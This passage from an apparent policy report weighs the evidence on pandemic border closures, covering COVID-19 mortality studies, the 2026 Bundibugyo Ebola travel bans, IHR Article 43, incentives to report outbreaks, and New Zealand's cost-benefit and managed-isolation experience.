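This does not show that closure raised mortality, because most of the places that never fully closed were rich, and many were in western Europe. The index also does not measure how well a country quarantines the people it admits, so China and Singapore never reached the top level even though they pursued elimination. Of the seven places with fewer deaths than expected over the two years, Iceland, Barbados, and Antigua and Barbuda never fully closed. The other four were Japan, Mongolia, New Zealand and Taiwan. Mongolia is landlocked between Russia and China, so a place did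 not have to be an island to have fewer deaths than expected.

The link between long closures and low mortality was clearest on poor islands. In the study's Oceania region, the six places with the longest closures all had an excess mortality of exactly zero. Deaths on small islands vary from year to year, so the zeros probably reflect an assumption in the mortality estimates that places without the virus had no extra deaths. The assumption is reasonable, but it makes the correlation look more like independent evidence than it is. Causation may also run the other way, because an island's government has less reason to keep the border closed once it has lost control of the virus.

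Boyd and colleagues found no consistent relation between border measures and economic growth. In *The impact of government responses to the COVID-19 pandemic on GDP growth*, König and Winkler (2021) studied 44 countries and found that those that pursued elimination had better health and no lower growth. They did not claim that elimination caused these results, because each country's circumstances had influenced its choice of strategy.

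Another problem is how they classified countries. They counted a country as pursuing elimination if it took its strongest measures while infections were very low, which gave them Australia, China, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. Boyd and colleagues excluded Japan and South Korea, and included Singapore and Taiwan. König and Winkler also thought that Argentina, Chile and Mexico might have attempted elimination and failed. If failed attempts are in the comparison group, the average for the successful countries overstates what another country could expect from attempting elimination.

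### Case growth after closures

*Did border closures slow SARS-CoV-2?* examines how reported cases changed in the weeks after a border closed. The researchers recorded more than 1,000 closures and matched each country that introduced one with countries that did not in the same week but were similar in income, age, political system, testing, vaccination and domestic lockdowns. The analysis covered 185 countries and territories up to April 2021. The table shows the estimated change in case growth two weeks after each measure, on a transformed scale where a negative number means slower growth.

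| Measure | Estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter domestic lockdown | −0.67 | −1.11 to −0.22 |
| Ban on some foreigners or routes | −0.04 | −0.34 to 0.23 |
| Ban on all foreigners, often with exceptions | 0.21 | −0.25 to 0.70 |
| The same ban, islands only | 0.73 | −0.25 to 1.88 |
| Ban on all but essential travel | −0.45 | −1.13 to 0.21 |

Only lockdowns had a clear effect. The result for islands surprised the team, which had expected early closure to help them, but the virus had already reached several of the islands before they closed. The effect of the strictest closures is uncertain because there were only 24 of them, and the plausible range includes an effect as large as that of a lockdown.

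*Quasi-experimental evaluation of national border closures on COVID-19 transmission* (Poirier, Rogers Van Katwyk and colleagues, 2023) examined 166 countries up to 8 June 2020 and found that closures slowed the virus for a time. The study estimated the reproduction number, R, from reported cases and compared its trend before and after each closure. R fell after 41 of the 103 complete closures, rose after 28 and showed no clear change after 34. Bans on particular countries did worse, with R falling after 12, rising after ten and showing no clear change after 12. Countries that closed their borders after 21 March were less likely to benefit.

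Poirier and colleagues matched similar countries and estimated that a total border closure lowered R by about 1.2, roughly half its value at the time, but they considered this figure too high because testing had been expanding. A fall this large is also hard to explain by travel alone, since closing a border does not change how many people a resident infects. Some of the fall may come from the way they calculated R. If 100 local cases lead to 100 more while 50 infected travellers arrive, R calculated from case counts is 1.5. Once the travellers stop coming, it drops to 1, although local transmission has not changed. When the team reran the country analysis with false closure dates, the effects shrank by 56 per cent but did not disappear, so other changes that spring probably explain part of the result.

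### Why the studies disagree

The matched study's finding of no effect on cases and Boyd and colleagues' finding of fewer deaths can both be right, because the studies measure different things. For example, a country with 10,000 infections that double every five days and 20 infected arrivals a day would gain 10,000 local infections and 100 imported ones in the next five days. Closing the border would prevent at most about 1 per cent of these new infections, which no study of national case counts could detect. An island with no infections that closes its border and stays at zero also shows no change in case growth, but two years later its death rate is lower because it has avoided an epidemic.

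Most closures came late. Sixty per cent of those that banned foreigners but admitted citizens began between 15 and 28 March 2020, when the virus was already spreading in many of the countries that imposed them. Some bans also prompted citizens to rush home, which could have raised infections for a few weeks. Because so many governments acted at once, few similar countries with open borders remained for comparison.

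Governments also closed borders because they feared a surge, so cases could rise after a closure even if it helped. Timing can instead make lockdowns look more effective than they were. Cases were growing unusually fast before lockdowns, and that growth would probably have slowed somewhat anyway as people became cautious.

The studies of deaths have the opposite weakness. They can detect when closure kept the virus out, but they have few examples of this, and the places that closed their borders were often also well governed, wealthy and isolated, which makes the effect of closure hard to separate. Their counts also stop at the end of 2021, when Omicron was only beginning to spread and China's largest wave was a year away.

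The outbreaks that followed when places relaxed their border controls are better evidence that the controls mattered. The Northern Mariana Islands had their first large wave after replacing quarantine with a vaccination rule, and Palau's first wave came within six months of the same change. Genetic data from New Zealand show many introductions of the virus before the border closed in 2020 and again after quarantine ended in 2022. Omicron arrived at about the same time as some of these changes, so the timing is not conclusive. But strict borders very likely did much to keep these places almost free of the virus for so long.

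### A deadlier or faster disease

Omicron provides some evidence of how exclusion would work against a faster-spreading disease, but it was an imperfect test. Australia and New Zealand were already giving up elimination when it arrived because most of their people had been vaccinated. Micronesia and the Marshall Islands maintained strict quarantine and kept Omicron out for about eight or nine months after it began spreading around the world, and Tuvalu kept it out for about a year. Very isolated places can therefore exclude even a highly transmissible virus for a time, but these countries did so by admitting very few people, and quarantine eventually failed in both Micronesia and the Marshall Islands.

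A faster-spreading pathogen also gives governments less time to decide. New Zealand reached the top level of border closure 20 days after its first detected case. In that time, infections that double every five days grow 16-fold, while infections that double every 2.5 days grow 256-fold. A lockdown that could eliminate the slower outbreak might come too late for the faster one.

COVID-19 provides even less evidence about a much deadlier disease. It killed too small a share of those it infected to show whether fear would make a closed border easier or harder to maintain. It also does not show how closed countries would manage if no vaccine arrived, because vaccination began about nine months after most borders closed. Without vaccines, New Zealand and Australia would have had to choose between staying closed indefinitely and letting the virus into a population with almost no immunity.

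The PHCC, a New Zealand public health group, argued in March 2026 that the country should keep the ability to close its border quickly and eliminate a disease in the most severe pandemics. The experience of COVID-19 supports this for an isolated country facing a disease that doctors can recognise and test for. But COVID-19 began in one city and governments had weeks of warning, so it provides no evidence on whether closing borders would work against a disease released in several countries at once.

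## The 2026 Ebola travel bans and the incentive to report

In May 2026 several governments responded to a new Ebola epidemic with travel bans, the largest test of such bans since COVID-19. Border officials have one advantage with Ebola that they lacked with COVID-19, because people with Ebola become infectious only after their symptoms begin. But the incubation period can last 21 days, so infected travellers can still pass every airport check, as four did in 2014–16.

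### The course of the outbreak

On 15 May 2026 Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, reported Ebola in Ituri, a north-eastern province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative of the virus behind the 2014–16 epidemic. Bundibugyo has no approved vaccine or treatment. WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May, according to ECDC's *Threat assessment brief* (2026).

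Officials believe the outbreak began weeks before they reported it, according to CIDRAP's *Uganda shuts DR Congo border as Ebola outbreak continues to grow*. ECDC (2026) cites a modelling estimate that there had been 3 to 10 times as many infections as reported cases by 13 June.

WHO (2026) had counted 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in the DRC by 17 November. The latest count, in WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), is 12,550 cases and 6,209 deaths by 2 December. The table also includes earlier counts from WHO, ECDC's *Estimation of the importation risk of Bundibugyo virus into the EU/EEA* (2026) and New Vision's *Africa CDC urges sustained vigilance, solidarity following imported Ebola case in France* (2026).

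| Date | Confirmed cases in the DRC | Confirmed deaths | New cases a week since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | 635 | – | – |
| 27 June | 1,118 | 291 | about 190 |
| 26 August | 5,794 | 2,786 | about 550 |
| 6 October | 8,728 | 4,205 | about 500 |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 5,678 | about 480 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 | about 440 |

Weekly cases roughly tripled over the summer and then levelled off. Ituri and North Kivu still account for more than 90 per cent of new cases. Health workers there are following up about 80 per cent of known contacts, below the target of 95 per cent, and armed conflict keeps them out of some areas.

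The early counts also made the disease look less deadly than it was. The share of confirmed patients who had died rose from 26 per cent in late June to 49 per cent by December. This is probably partly because deaths lag behind cases, so a government that wanted a reliable death rate would have had to wait months.

Four other countries have found infected people who arrived by ordinary travel or caught the disease from someone who did. Uganda had 20 confirmed cases and two deaths after people brought the virus from the DRC in May. France detected one imported case in June. Kenya became the fourth country to confirm the disease, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Kenya confirms first imported Bundibugyo virus disease case; WHO supports control efforts* (2026). The first patient there had come from the DRC through Uganda and died on 5 October. By late October, Kenya had nine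 cases and two deaths. Nigeria confirmed a case in its capital, Abuja, on 20 October.

Germany and the Netherlands also treated patients, but these patients had known infections and came by medical evacuation. By 17 November no further country had reported a case, and Kenya and Nigeria had each begun the 42-day countdown to declaring their outbreaks over.

### The travel measures

| Date in 2026 | Government | Measure |
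|---|---|---|
| 18 May | United States | Suspends entry for foreigners who were in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan in the past 21 days |
| 22 May | United States | Ends the exemption for green-card holders (permanent residents) |
| Late May | Uganda | Closes its border with the DRC, except for aid, food, cargo and security |
| 28 August | Canada | Extends its hold on visa and immigration decisions for residents of the same three countries |
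| 23 October | Uganda | Bars people who have been in the DRC from passing through on their way elsewhere |
| 3 November | United States | Requires everyone flying in to sign that they have not been in the DRC for 21 days |
| 27 November | Canada | Extends its measures again, by 90 days |

CDC followed its *Order* (2026) suspending entry with further orders in June, July, August, September and October, most of them lasting about 30 days. The suspension was still in force on 25 November, according to Prokerala's *US extends health entry rule for green-card holders* (2026). Hindustan Times' *US extends public health rule allowing entry restrictions on green card holders* (2026) reports that CDC has extended a separate regulation to 25 May 2027. That regulation allows CDC to include green-card holders in such orders but does not itself bar anyone from entering.

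The signed statement, which CDC's *Order* (2026) on air travel calls an attestation, covers even flight crews and people who only changed planes in the DRC. It also covers American citizens, whom the entry suspension exempts. Anyone who has been in the DRC must wait 21 days after leaving before boarding a flight to the United States. This rule runs until 18 December unless CDC changes it, according to James's *New Ebola travel rule kicks in for all passengers heading to US* (2026).

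Canada's measures now run until 25 February 2027. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Government of Canada extends temporary border measures* (2026) says that they suspend visas and permits for people outside Canada who gave one of the three countries as their residence when they applied. The suspension therefore still blocks an applicant who gave Congo as their residence but has since spent six months in Belgium, and it does not cover a resident of Kenya who was in Ituri last week.

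Uganda's closure had stricter rules than either of these. Anyone who entered from the DRC without an exemption had to spend 21 days in isolation, the full incubation period. Yet by early October at least one infected traveller from the DRC had reached Kenya through Uganda.

#### One traveller, two accounts

The Nigerian case shows how much a travel rule that names specific countries depends on knowing where someone has been. According to Africa CDC's director, the patient lived in Abuja and had been on holiday in Kampala, Uganda (allAfrica, *Nigeria's First Ebola Patient Is Diplomat's Wife Who Holidayed in Uganda*, 2026). She flew home on 3 October and fell ill on 6 October. She first sought treatment for what she thought was malaria, and a second hospital admitted her on 11 October.

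Ugandan officials disagreed, saying preliminary information showed that she had gone to eastern DRC on business and had only passed through Uganda, without symptoms. allAfrica's *Uganda Restricts Transit for Travellers From DR Congo* (2026) reports that her virus was highly similar to that of Kenya's first patient, and that both patients had gone through Entebbe airport on 3 October. One may have infected the other, or both may have caught it from a related source.

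Suppose a foreigner with the same history had tried to fly to New York under the current rules. If Africa CDC is right and she had never been in the DRC, she could have signed the attestation truthfully, and only the entry suspension, which also covers Uganda, would have stopped her. If Uganda is right, both rules would have stopped her, provided she told the truth. Uganda's new transit rule would have caught her only in that case, and only if officials had learned about the business trip.

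Any symptom check would have missed her on either account. Nigeria confirmed her infection two weeks after she fell ill, so a faster diagnosis in Abuja could have reduced the risk to others more than another check at Entebbe.

### What the models expected

In June, ECDC estimated how likely an infected traveller was to reach Europe. It first modelled the epidemic among the 13.4 million people of Ituri and North Kivu, dividing them into those who were susceptible, infected but not yet infectious, infectious, recovered or dead. It then assumed that people with early symptoms were 10 per cent less likely to travel than healthy people, and those with later symptoms, such as vomiting or bleeding, 90 per cent less likely.

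The result was one importation for every 24,000 travellers from the two provinces to Europe (plausible range 13,000 to 54,000). If 100 people made the journey between 11 and 25 June, the chance of at least one importation was 0.45 per cent. ECDC thought 100 was probably too high, because several nearby airports had closed. The estimate excludes returning aid and health workers, who were three of the four infected travellers in 2014–16.

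The figure also shows why checking for symptoms on arrival would be so inefficient. Among 24,000 travellers, hundreds could have a fever or an upset stomach for reasons other than Ebola. Staff would have to isolate and test all of them to find one infected traveller, and would miss that traveller if they had no symptoms.

Fanelli, Parino and colleagues at Sorbonne University (2026) examined what would happen if the epidemic moved. In *Risk of international importation of Bundibugyo Ebola virus disease to Europe*, they used 2024 airline data to compare six places from which infected people might fly. They calculated only relative risks, so their figures cannot show how likely a case in France was in the first place.

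| Where the virus is spreading | Risk of importation to France, compared with eastern DRC alone |
|---|---|
| Western Uganda as well | about the same |
| South Sudan as well | 3 times |
| Kampala as well | 20 times |
| Kigali, the capital of Rwanda, as well | 30 times |
| Kinshasa, the capital of the DRC, as well | 75 times |

A ban that stops 90 per cent of travellers cuts the risk to a tenth. Spread in Kampala would have raised it 20-fold, so even with such a ban, France would have faced twice the risk it faced with no ban and no epidemic in Kampala. By stopping its outbreak at 20 cases, Uganda therefore probably did more to protect Europe than most travel bans could have, and no French or American rule could have replaced that work.

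#### Colizza's review and the bans of 2014

*Travel control measures during emerging epidemic outbreaks* (Colizza, 2026), the fullest case against the bans, came out in the same week as the first ban. It reviews the evidence and concludes that once a disease is established at its source, broad restrictions can delay international spread by days or weeks but are unlikely to prevent it.

Her main example is West Africa in 2014, when airlines suspended flights and governments closed borders to Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Air traffic from the three countries fell by about 60 per cent overall, about 40 per cent to Europe and more than 70 per cent to several African countries. In simulations with GLEAM, the model used for the Wuhan travel ban, these reductions delayed Ebola's arrival by one to two weeks in Europe and by at most a month elsewhere in Africa.

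The delay formula, which also assumes exponential growth, gives much the same answer. If cases double every two and a half weeks, a 40 per cent cut in travel gives a delay of 13 days and a 70 per cent cut gives 30. Colizza also helped produce the 2014 simulations, so her review is not an independent check on them.

Weekly cases in the DRC have been roughly level since the autumn, so growth is not offsetting the effect of a travel restriction. While cases stay level, a ban that stops 60 per cent of travellers prevents 60 per cent of importations for as long as it lasts. A country that would have received one infected traveller a year receives one every two and a half years. Colizza's "days or weeks" fairly describes what bans did in the summer of 2014, but it understates what they could do during a long plateau like this one.

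### Whether the bans kept Ebola away

The United States has had no imported cases other than medical evacuations. Few were to be expected even without the ban, though the government could credit it for their absence. Van Zandvoort and colleagues found that past epidemics led to 0.17 cases outside Africa per 1,000 reported cases in Africa, excluding medical evacuations. At that rate, 12,550 cases would lead to about two across all countries outside Africa.

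The actual number so far is one, in France. If two were expected and the bans did nothing, there would still be a 37 per cent chance of seeing one or none. Exactly one case would be somewhat more likely if the bans had halved the expected number (37 per cent) than if they had done nothing (25 per cent), but that difference is far too small to show whether the bans reduced the number of cases.

The baseline could also be too low or too high. It comes mostly from the 2014–16 epidemic, when restrictions had already cut air travel by more than half, so more cases might have left if borders had been open. But that epidemic reached capital cities with international airports, while most of the present one is in provinces from which few people fly abroad.

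ECDC's model supports the same conclusion. Suppose 100 people had travelled from the two provinces to Europe every fortnight from mid-May to early December, and the infected share had been three times its June level throughout. The expected number of imported cases would have been about 0.18, which gives about a one in six chance of at least one. A ban that stopped nine-tenths of these travellers would have lowered the expected number by about 0.16.

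Most European governments monitored people with known exposure instead of banning entry, so Europe offers a rough comparison with the United States. Europe had one imported case and the United States had none. With numbers this small, the two policies could be equally effective, or one could be several times more effective than the other.

Bans probably matter more close to the outbreak, where many more people cross the border. Uganda had eight confirmed cases when it closed its border in late May and 19 by 11 June, though some of those 19 people had probably caught the disease before the closure. Uganda confirmed only one more case after 11 June. It detected none after 16 July, while the DRC's total grew several times over.

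This is the outbreak's best evidence for a border closure, but it is weak. Uganda was also tracing contacts and isolating patients, and WHO's emergency committee praised its rapid control of the disease (*Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). The long border has many unofficial crossings, so nobody knows how much the closure reduced travel. The infected traveller who reached Kenya shows that the protection was incomplete by October.

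#### The hantavirus cluster

A cluster of Andes hantavirus on a cruise ship, also in May 2026, posed a different problem for border officials. People usually catch hantaviruses from rodents, but the Andes virus can pass from person to person, and symptoms can take up to about six weeks to appear. A 14-day quarantine would therefore end before some infected passengers had symptoms.

A ban on one country would have done little, because cruise passengers come from many countries and go home to them. But a ship has a passenger list, so health workers can find everyone who was on board and monitor them for six weeks, which is impossible for the 13 million people of Ituri and North Kivu. When officials know who was exposed, monitoring those people makes more sense than restricting everyone who shares their nationality or route.

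CDC considered a similar approach for Ebola. Some commenters on its green-card rule asked it to judge travellers by exactly where they had been and what they had done there. According to Prokerala, the agency accepted that this could identify differences in exposure but said it would be harder to do with its staff and money.

### What Article 43 allows

The International Health Regulations are meant to balance two duties. A country that finds a potential international emergency must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing it. In return, other countries should avoid needless interference with travel and trade, but this duty is much weaker than the first.

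Article 43 lets a government impose stricter measures than WHO recommends if they rest on scientific evidence and restrict travel no more than reasonably available alternatives that would protect health equally well. A government that keeps travellers out for more than 24 hours must give WHO its reasons within 48 hours and review the measure within three months.

WHO can ask a government to reconsider a travel ban, and an affected country can ask for talks. Neither can force the government to change the ban, and the regulations set no penalty for refusing. WHO's emergency recommendations are also non-binding.

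The phrase "reasonably available" is open to interpretation. In its latest recommendations, issued on 25 November, WHO called for targeted measures to identify and assess travellers who may have been exposed (Xinhua, *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research*, 2026). Critics of the American ban can cite Europe as proof that such measures are feasible, while CDC can reply that it lacks the staff for them. Article 43 does not designate anyone to settle that disagreement, and arbitration requires both sides to consent.

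The choice of countries is harder to defend. In late November the American suspension still covered South Sudan, which had reported no confirmed cases, and Uganda, which had reported none since July. It did not cover Kenya, which had nine confirmed cases in October. CDC argues that people cross South Sudan's borders easily and that surveillance there is poor, whereas all of Kenya's later cases were linked to one known patient. This is a reasonable account of the risk in South Sudan, but Uganda had found and stopped its outbreak, so it looks more like Kenya.

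WHO's member states amended the regulations in 2024. The amendments created a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", along with a committee to help countries carry out the rules and a mechanism to help fund that work. Some governments had wanted tighter limits on travel measures, but the final text still lets each government decide which measures to impose and gives WHO no power to overrule it.

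The amendments took effect in September 2025, except in countries that had rejected them, including the United States and Italy. The American government objected that the changes would give WHO too much influence over domestic health policy, and left the organisation in January 2026. The rejection makes little practical difference for travel bans, since the amended rules would not have stopped the American suspension either.

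### Whether bans punish honest reporting

Many public health officials object to travel bans because governments that see a country lose its flights after reporting an outbreak may decide to keep quiet about their own. Late reporting could do other countries a lot of harm, because when infections double every five days, a three-week delay can let almost 20 times as many infected travellers leave.

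The incentive depends on how likely the outbreak is to come out anyway. Suppose reporting brings a country help worth H and restrictions that cost it C. If it stays silent, others discover the outbreak with probability d and impose the same restrictions. The government does better to report if

H > (1 − d) × C.

With help worth 20 and restrictions costing 100, a government should report only if the chance of discovery is above 80 per cent. If the restrictions last half as long and cost 50, the threshold falls to 60 per cent. Shorter bans, more help and better surveillance by other countries, such as testing aircraft wastewater, would all strengthen the case for reporting. The formula leaves out the lives saved by acting early and any shame at being caught, both of which also favour reporting.

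In *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (2011), Anup Malani and Ramanan Laxminarayan model reporting as a game between a country and its trading partners, and find that some sanctions encourage disclosure. If partners also restrict countries that they merely suspect of missing an outbreak, a country has less to lose by reporting, because staying silent no longer protects it from restrictions. Restrictions of this kind, such as those on South Sudan, may be unfair to a country with no known cases, but they remove a reason to hide a case.

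#### South Africa and Omicron

The standard example is South Africa, whose scientists reported a new COVID-19 variant, later called Omicron, to WHO on 24 November 2021. Within two days Britain had stopped flights from six southern African countries, and the United States soon barred most foreigners who had been in any of eight countries in the region. South Africa's foreign ministry compared the bans to punishing the country for its skill in sequencing viruses. South African scientists warned that the loss of flights could leave them short of laboratory supplies.

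The bans also started too late. Dutch laboratories found Omicron in a sample taken on 19 November, five days before South Africa reported the variant. The United States lifted its ban at the end of December, when Omicron was already spreading widely there.

The bans did not visibly discourage South African scientists from reporting new variants. In April 2022 they promptly reported two more, BA.4 and BA.5. But South Africa has independent universities that publish quickly, and its government would have struggled to silence them. A country with one state laboratory could respond differently to bans.

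#### Rwanda and Tanzania

Rwanda declared an outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, on 27 September 2024. It reported cases openly and ended the outbreak by December, with 66 cases and 15 deaths. The United States advised Americans against non-essential trips to Rwanda and sent passengers arriving from there through three airports for screening, but did not ban them. Africa CDC protested that these measures penalised a country handling its outbreak well.

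A few weeks after Rwanda's outbreak ended, WHO reported suspected Marburg in neighbouring Tanzania. The health minister said tests had found no Marburg, but within a week the president confirmed the outbreak. Tanzania depends heavily on tourism and had just watched what happened to Rwanda, so the denial fits the theory that travel restrictions discourage reporting. But nobody has shown that fear of restrictions caused it. The first samples may have been negative, and the government also had domestic reasons to avoid alarm.

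#### Uganda in 2026

Uganda has the strongest complaint. It reported its cases, stopped the outbreak and declared it over in August after 42 days without a new infection. More than three months later, the United States and Canada still restricted people from Uganda. Uganda's government protested that blanket restrictions were unfair and ignored the country's success. Qatar lifted its restrictions only in late November, allowing Ugandans to take up jobs there again (Xinhua, *Qatar lifts Ebola-related travel restrictions on Ugandans*, 2026).

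Controlling the outbreak brought Uganda little relief from the bans, so C in the formula stayed high whatever the government did. Restrictions that ended automatically once WHO declared an outbreak over would have rewarded Uganda for controlling it, although the country would still have faced the risk of new cases from the DRC.

The dispute over Nigeria's patient suggests that when the label "affected country" brings travel bans, governments also have a reason to argue over the source of a case at the moment when they most need to share information. allAfrica's *Uganda Seeks Details of Nigeria's Confirmed Ebola Case* (2026) reports that when Nigeria announced that the patient had flown in from Uganda, Ugandan officials replied that passing through the country did not prove she had caught Ebola there. They asked for her travel and medical records, which they needed for contact tracing, but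 they also had an interest in showing that the infection had come from somewhere else.

#### What the evidence shows

No study has clearly shown that countries report outbreaks later because of travel bans. This would be hard to show, because a successfully hidden outbreak leaves no report to study, and a late report can have many causes. The DRC's warning came weeks late in 2026, but conflict in Ituri and the rarity of the virus, Bundibugyo, can explain the delay without any concealment. ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* warns doctors that laboratory tests designed for the more common Ebola virus can miss Bundibugyo.

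There is some reason to hope that governments will report outbreaks despite the risk of restrictions. Kenya notified WHO within about a day of its first patient's death, and Nigeria announced its case publicly, although both governments had watched Uganda struggle with restrictions for months. But these are only two cases, and in both the patient was already in a hospital where the news would probably have got out.

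Travel bans plausibly discourage countries from reporting outbreaks, and the harm to countries that report is well documented, but the effect on the timing of later reports is unknown. For Ebola, this is a reason for distant countries to avoid bans, which prevent so few importations there that even a small delay in the next warning could outweigh the benefit. An island facing a disease as contagious as COVID-19 and far more deadly has much more to gain from closing its border, and could reasonably do so even if that somewhat weakened the incentive to report.

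## What closure costs and what the time gained is worth

The cost of a closed border grows every week, and a country gains little if it reopens before its people have some protection against the disease. Closure is therefore worth its cost only if the country uses the time to arrange that protection and can stay closed until it is in place.

### The New Zealand cost-benefit study

Three years before COVID-19, *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats* (Boyd, Baker, Wilson and others) compared the cost of closing New Zealand's border with the cost of a severe pandemic in two scenarios. In Scenario A, 40 per cent of people catch the disease and 0.275 per cent of the population (12,400 people) die, which is half the death rate of New Zealanders of European descent in 1918. In Scenario B, half the population catches the disease and 2.75 per cent of the population (124,000 people)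 die.

The researchers valued a year of healthy life at NZ$45,000, roughly the country's annual output per person. That made saving a child under five worth about NZ$1.3 million and saving someone in their late sixties worth about NZ$520,000. Including medical care, the pandemic would cost NZ$14.4 billion in Scenario A and NZ$120.6 billion in Scenario B. The main cost of closure was lost tourist spending. The table shows the net benefit of closure in billions of New Zealand dollars.

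| Closure | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks, trade continues | +12.8 | +119.0 |
| 26 weeks, trade continues | +11.0 | +117.2 |
| 26 weeks, but the disease gets in and cases fall by only 10% | −3.7 | +6.9 |
| 12 weeks, half of trade lost | −5.6 | +100.6 |
| 12 weeks, all trade lost | −23.2 | +82.9 |
| 26 weeks, all trade lost | −52.5 | +53.7 |

In Scenario A, how long a closure is worthwhile depends on whether trade continues. Tourists spent about NZ$132 million a week, while cargo imports and exports came to NZ$1.96 billion a week. Preventing Scenario A would justify a closure of 109 weeks if only tourism stopped, but just seven weeks if trade stopped too. If both then took about three months to recover, the limit would fall to about one week. In Scenario B, a closure would be worthwhile for about a year even if it stopped all trade.

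The estimate of trade losses is probably too high. The researchers counted the full value of everything the country would have bought and sold, but they pointed out that trees can keep growing, cattle can stay on pasture, and exporters can store wool and milk powder. But a missing import can cost far more than its price if, for example, a power station cannot run without it.

Almost all of the benefit comes from the value placed on lives. When the researchers counted only savings to the health system, a 12-week closure had a net benefit of NZ$0.3 billion and a 26-week closure had a net loss of NZ$0.6 billion. These figures were the same in both scenarios because the researchers assumed a limit on how many people hospitals could admit.

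The value of closure also depends on whether it works. In Scenario A, with trade continuing and tourism recovering slowly, a successful 26-week closure gains NZ$9.3 billion and a failed one loses NZ$3.7 billion, so closure is worth trying if its chance of success is above about 28 per cent. In Scenario B, closure pays even if it fails, provided trade continues. If trade stops, closure needs about an even chance of success to be worth trying.

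The 10 per cent reduction in cases after a failed closure is an assumption. A country that gained three months and did nothing with them might see no reduction.

#### A closure four times as long

New Zealand's actual closure lasted about 101 weeks, almost four times the longest closure in the table. It also needed a quarantine system, which the study left out. That system had a budget of just under NZ$1 billion for 2021–22. If quarantine is included at that rate, preventing Scenario A would justify about 95 weeks of closure.

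Modellers had estimated that COVID-19 would kill 12,600 to 33,000 people in New Zealand if it spread widely, and Scenario A is a reasonable stand-in for the low end of that range. By the study's method, the real closure would have roughly broken even at that low end. The true benefit may have been smaller, because COVID-19 mostly killed older people, whose lives are valued less under this method. But the true cost was also smaller, because much of the lost tourism would have disappeared anyway in a global pandemic. Boyd and colleagues later found no consistent relation between border measures and economic growth, which also suggests that the study overstated the cost.

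### What a closed country still needs

New Zealand could feed itself, because it is a major producer of meat, fish, dairy, fruit and vegetables, but it could not easily replace imported fuel. Its only oil refinery stopped refining in 2022, so the diesel for its farms and lorries comes by ship. Australia exports coal and gas but imports most of its refined fuel. Iceland generates nearly all its electricity from rivers and underground heat, but its fishing fleet needs imported oil. All three also depend on imported medicines and machine parts, and the smallest Pacific islands import much of their food as well.

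Stockpiles postpone this problem. A 60-day supply of diesel lasts 120 days if rationing halves consumption, and then a tanker has to come in. Spare parts are harder to plan for, because nobody knows which machine will break. Esvelt recommends that governments work out in advance which failures would stop food, water, power or health care, look for local suppliers, and store the parts they cannot get at home.

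Every delivery could bring in the disease. Suppose 200 crew members reach an island each week, one in 500 is infected, and each infected person would have a 30 per cent chance of starting an outbreak if free to mix with residents. About ten infected people would arrive over 26 weeks, and the island's chance of avoiding an outbreak would depend on how well it isolated them.

| Share of infected crew kept from mixing with residents | Chance of escape over 26 weeks | Over 52 weeks |
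|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | under 1% |
| 90% | 73% | 54% |
| 99% | 97% | 94% |

On the New Zealand study's figures, continuing cargo trade would be worth the risk in both scenarios, even with the 90 per cent system. Trade over 26 weeks is worth NZ$51 billion, while a 27 per cent chance of failure means an expected loss of about NZ$3.5 billion in Scenario A and NZ$29 billion in Scenario B. For a disease that killed ten times as many people as Scenario B, the expected loss would be about NZ$285 billion, and the island should stop trade unless it could isolate crews much better. With 99 per cent isolation, the expected loss would fall to about NZ$33 billion, less than the value of the trade.

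Freight can continue when borders close to travellers, as it did during COVID-19. According to Think Global Health, world trade fell sharply in mid-2020 but was back to its pre-pandemic level by early 2021. The United States and Canada treated all trade as essential and accepted that lorry drivers and cargo pilots would bring in some infections. Australia, China and New Zealand instead moved cargo to local trains and lorries without admitting the foreign workers who had brought it. Under such rules, some container ship crews spent months at sea, unable to go ashore.

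This is good evidence about a disease that killed around 1 per cent of the people it infected. In a much deadlier pandemic, foreign factories might close and sailors might refuse to sail, so an island could lose its imports even with an open port. The New Zealand researchers also considered routing all cargo through one guarded port and one guarded airport, with the workers living on site. They assumed this would halve trade. Closure would then be a net loss in Scenario A but still clearly worthwhile in Scenario B.

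### Citizens who could not go home

New Zealand never barred its own citizens, but it admitted them only as fast as its quarantine hotels had room. By late 2021 it had 33 of these hotels, with about 4,000 rooms available each fortnight. Nearly a million New Zealanders lived abroad. At about 1.4 people per room, bringing them all home would have taken seven years.

From November 2020, travellers needed a voucher for a room before they could fly. On 7 July 2021 officials released 3,317 vouchers, which people booked within two hours. In August people booked about 400 more within five minutes. Some people paid programmers to watch the booking site for them. In September the government replaced first-come, first-served booking with a lottery, which it called a virtual lobby.

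Grounded Kiwis, a group of New Zealanders stuck abroad, took the government to court. In *Grounded Kiwis Group Incorporated v Minister of Health*, Mallon (2022) ruled that compulsory quarantine and the voucher requirement were justified limits on citizens' right to return, but that a lottery was not an appropriate way to allocate rooms. The lottery gave no priority to citizens over non-citizens, to people in need or to people who had waited longest, and the emergency scheme was too narrow to make up for this. Mallon also found that the government had not shown that a fairer system would have weakened its defence against the virus.

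Under these rules, Charlotte Bellis, a pregnant journalist working in Qatar, could not get a quarantine room in January 2022, when about 90 per cent of New Zealanders had been vaccinated. The Taliban offered her refuge in Afghanistan. The New Zealand government let her in after she publicised her case, but Think Global Health reports that she was one of 30 pregnant women who could not get places. *COVID-19 response sparks deep divisions, lasting trauma, and critical lessons* (Lynch, 2024) describes a woman who did not see her daughters for 18 months.

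The country's Chief Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, received more than 270 about the system. In *Chief Ombudsman's opinion under the Ombudsmen Act*, Boshier (2022) concluded that the system had caused "immense stress and frustration for tens of thousands of people". He found that officials had acted unreasonably by giving too little weight to individual circumstances in their advice, but had not acted unreasonably in their efforts to find more rooms. The responsible ministry told him that quarantine had stopped more than 4,600 cases at the border.

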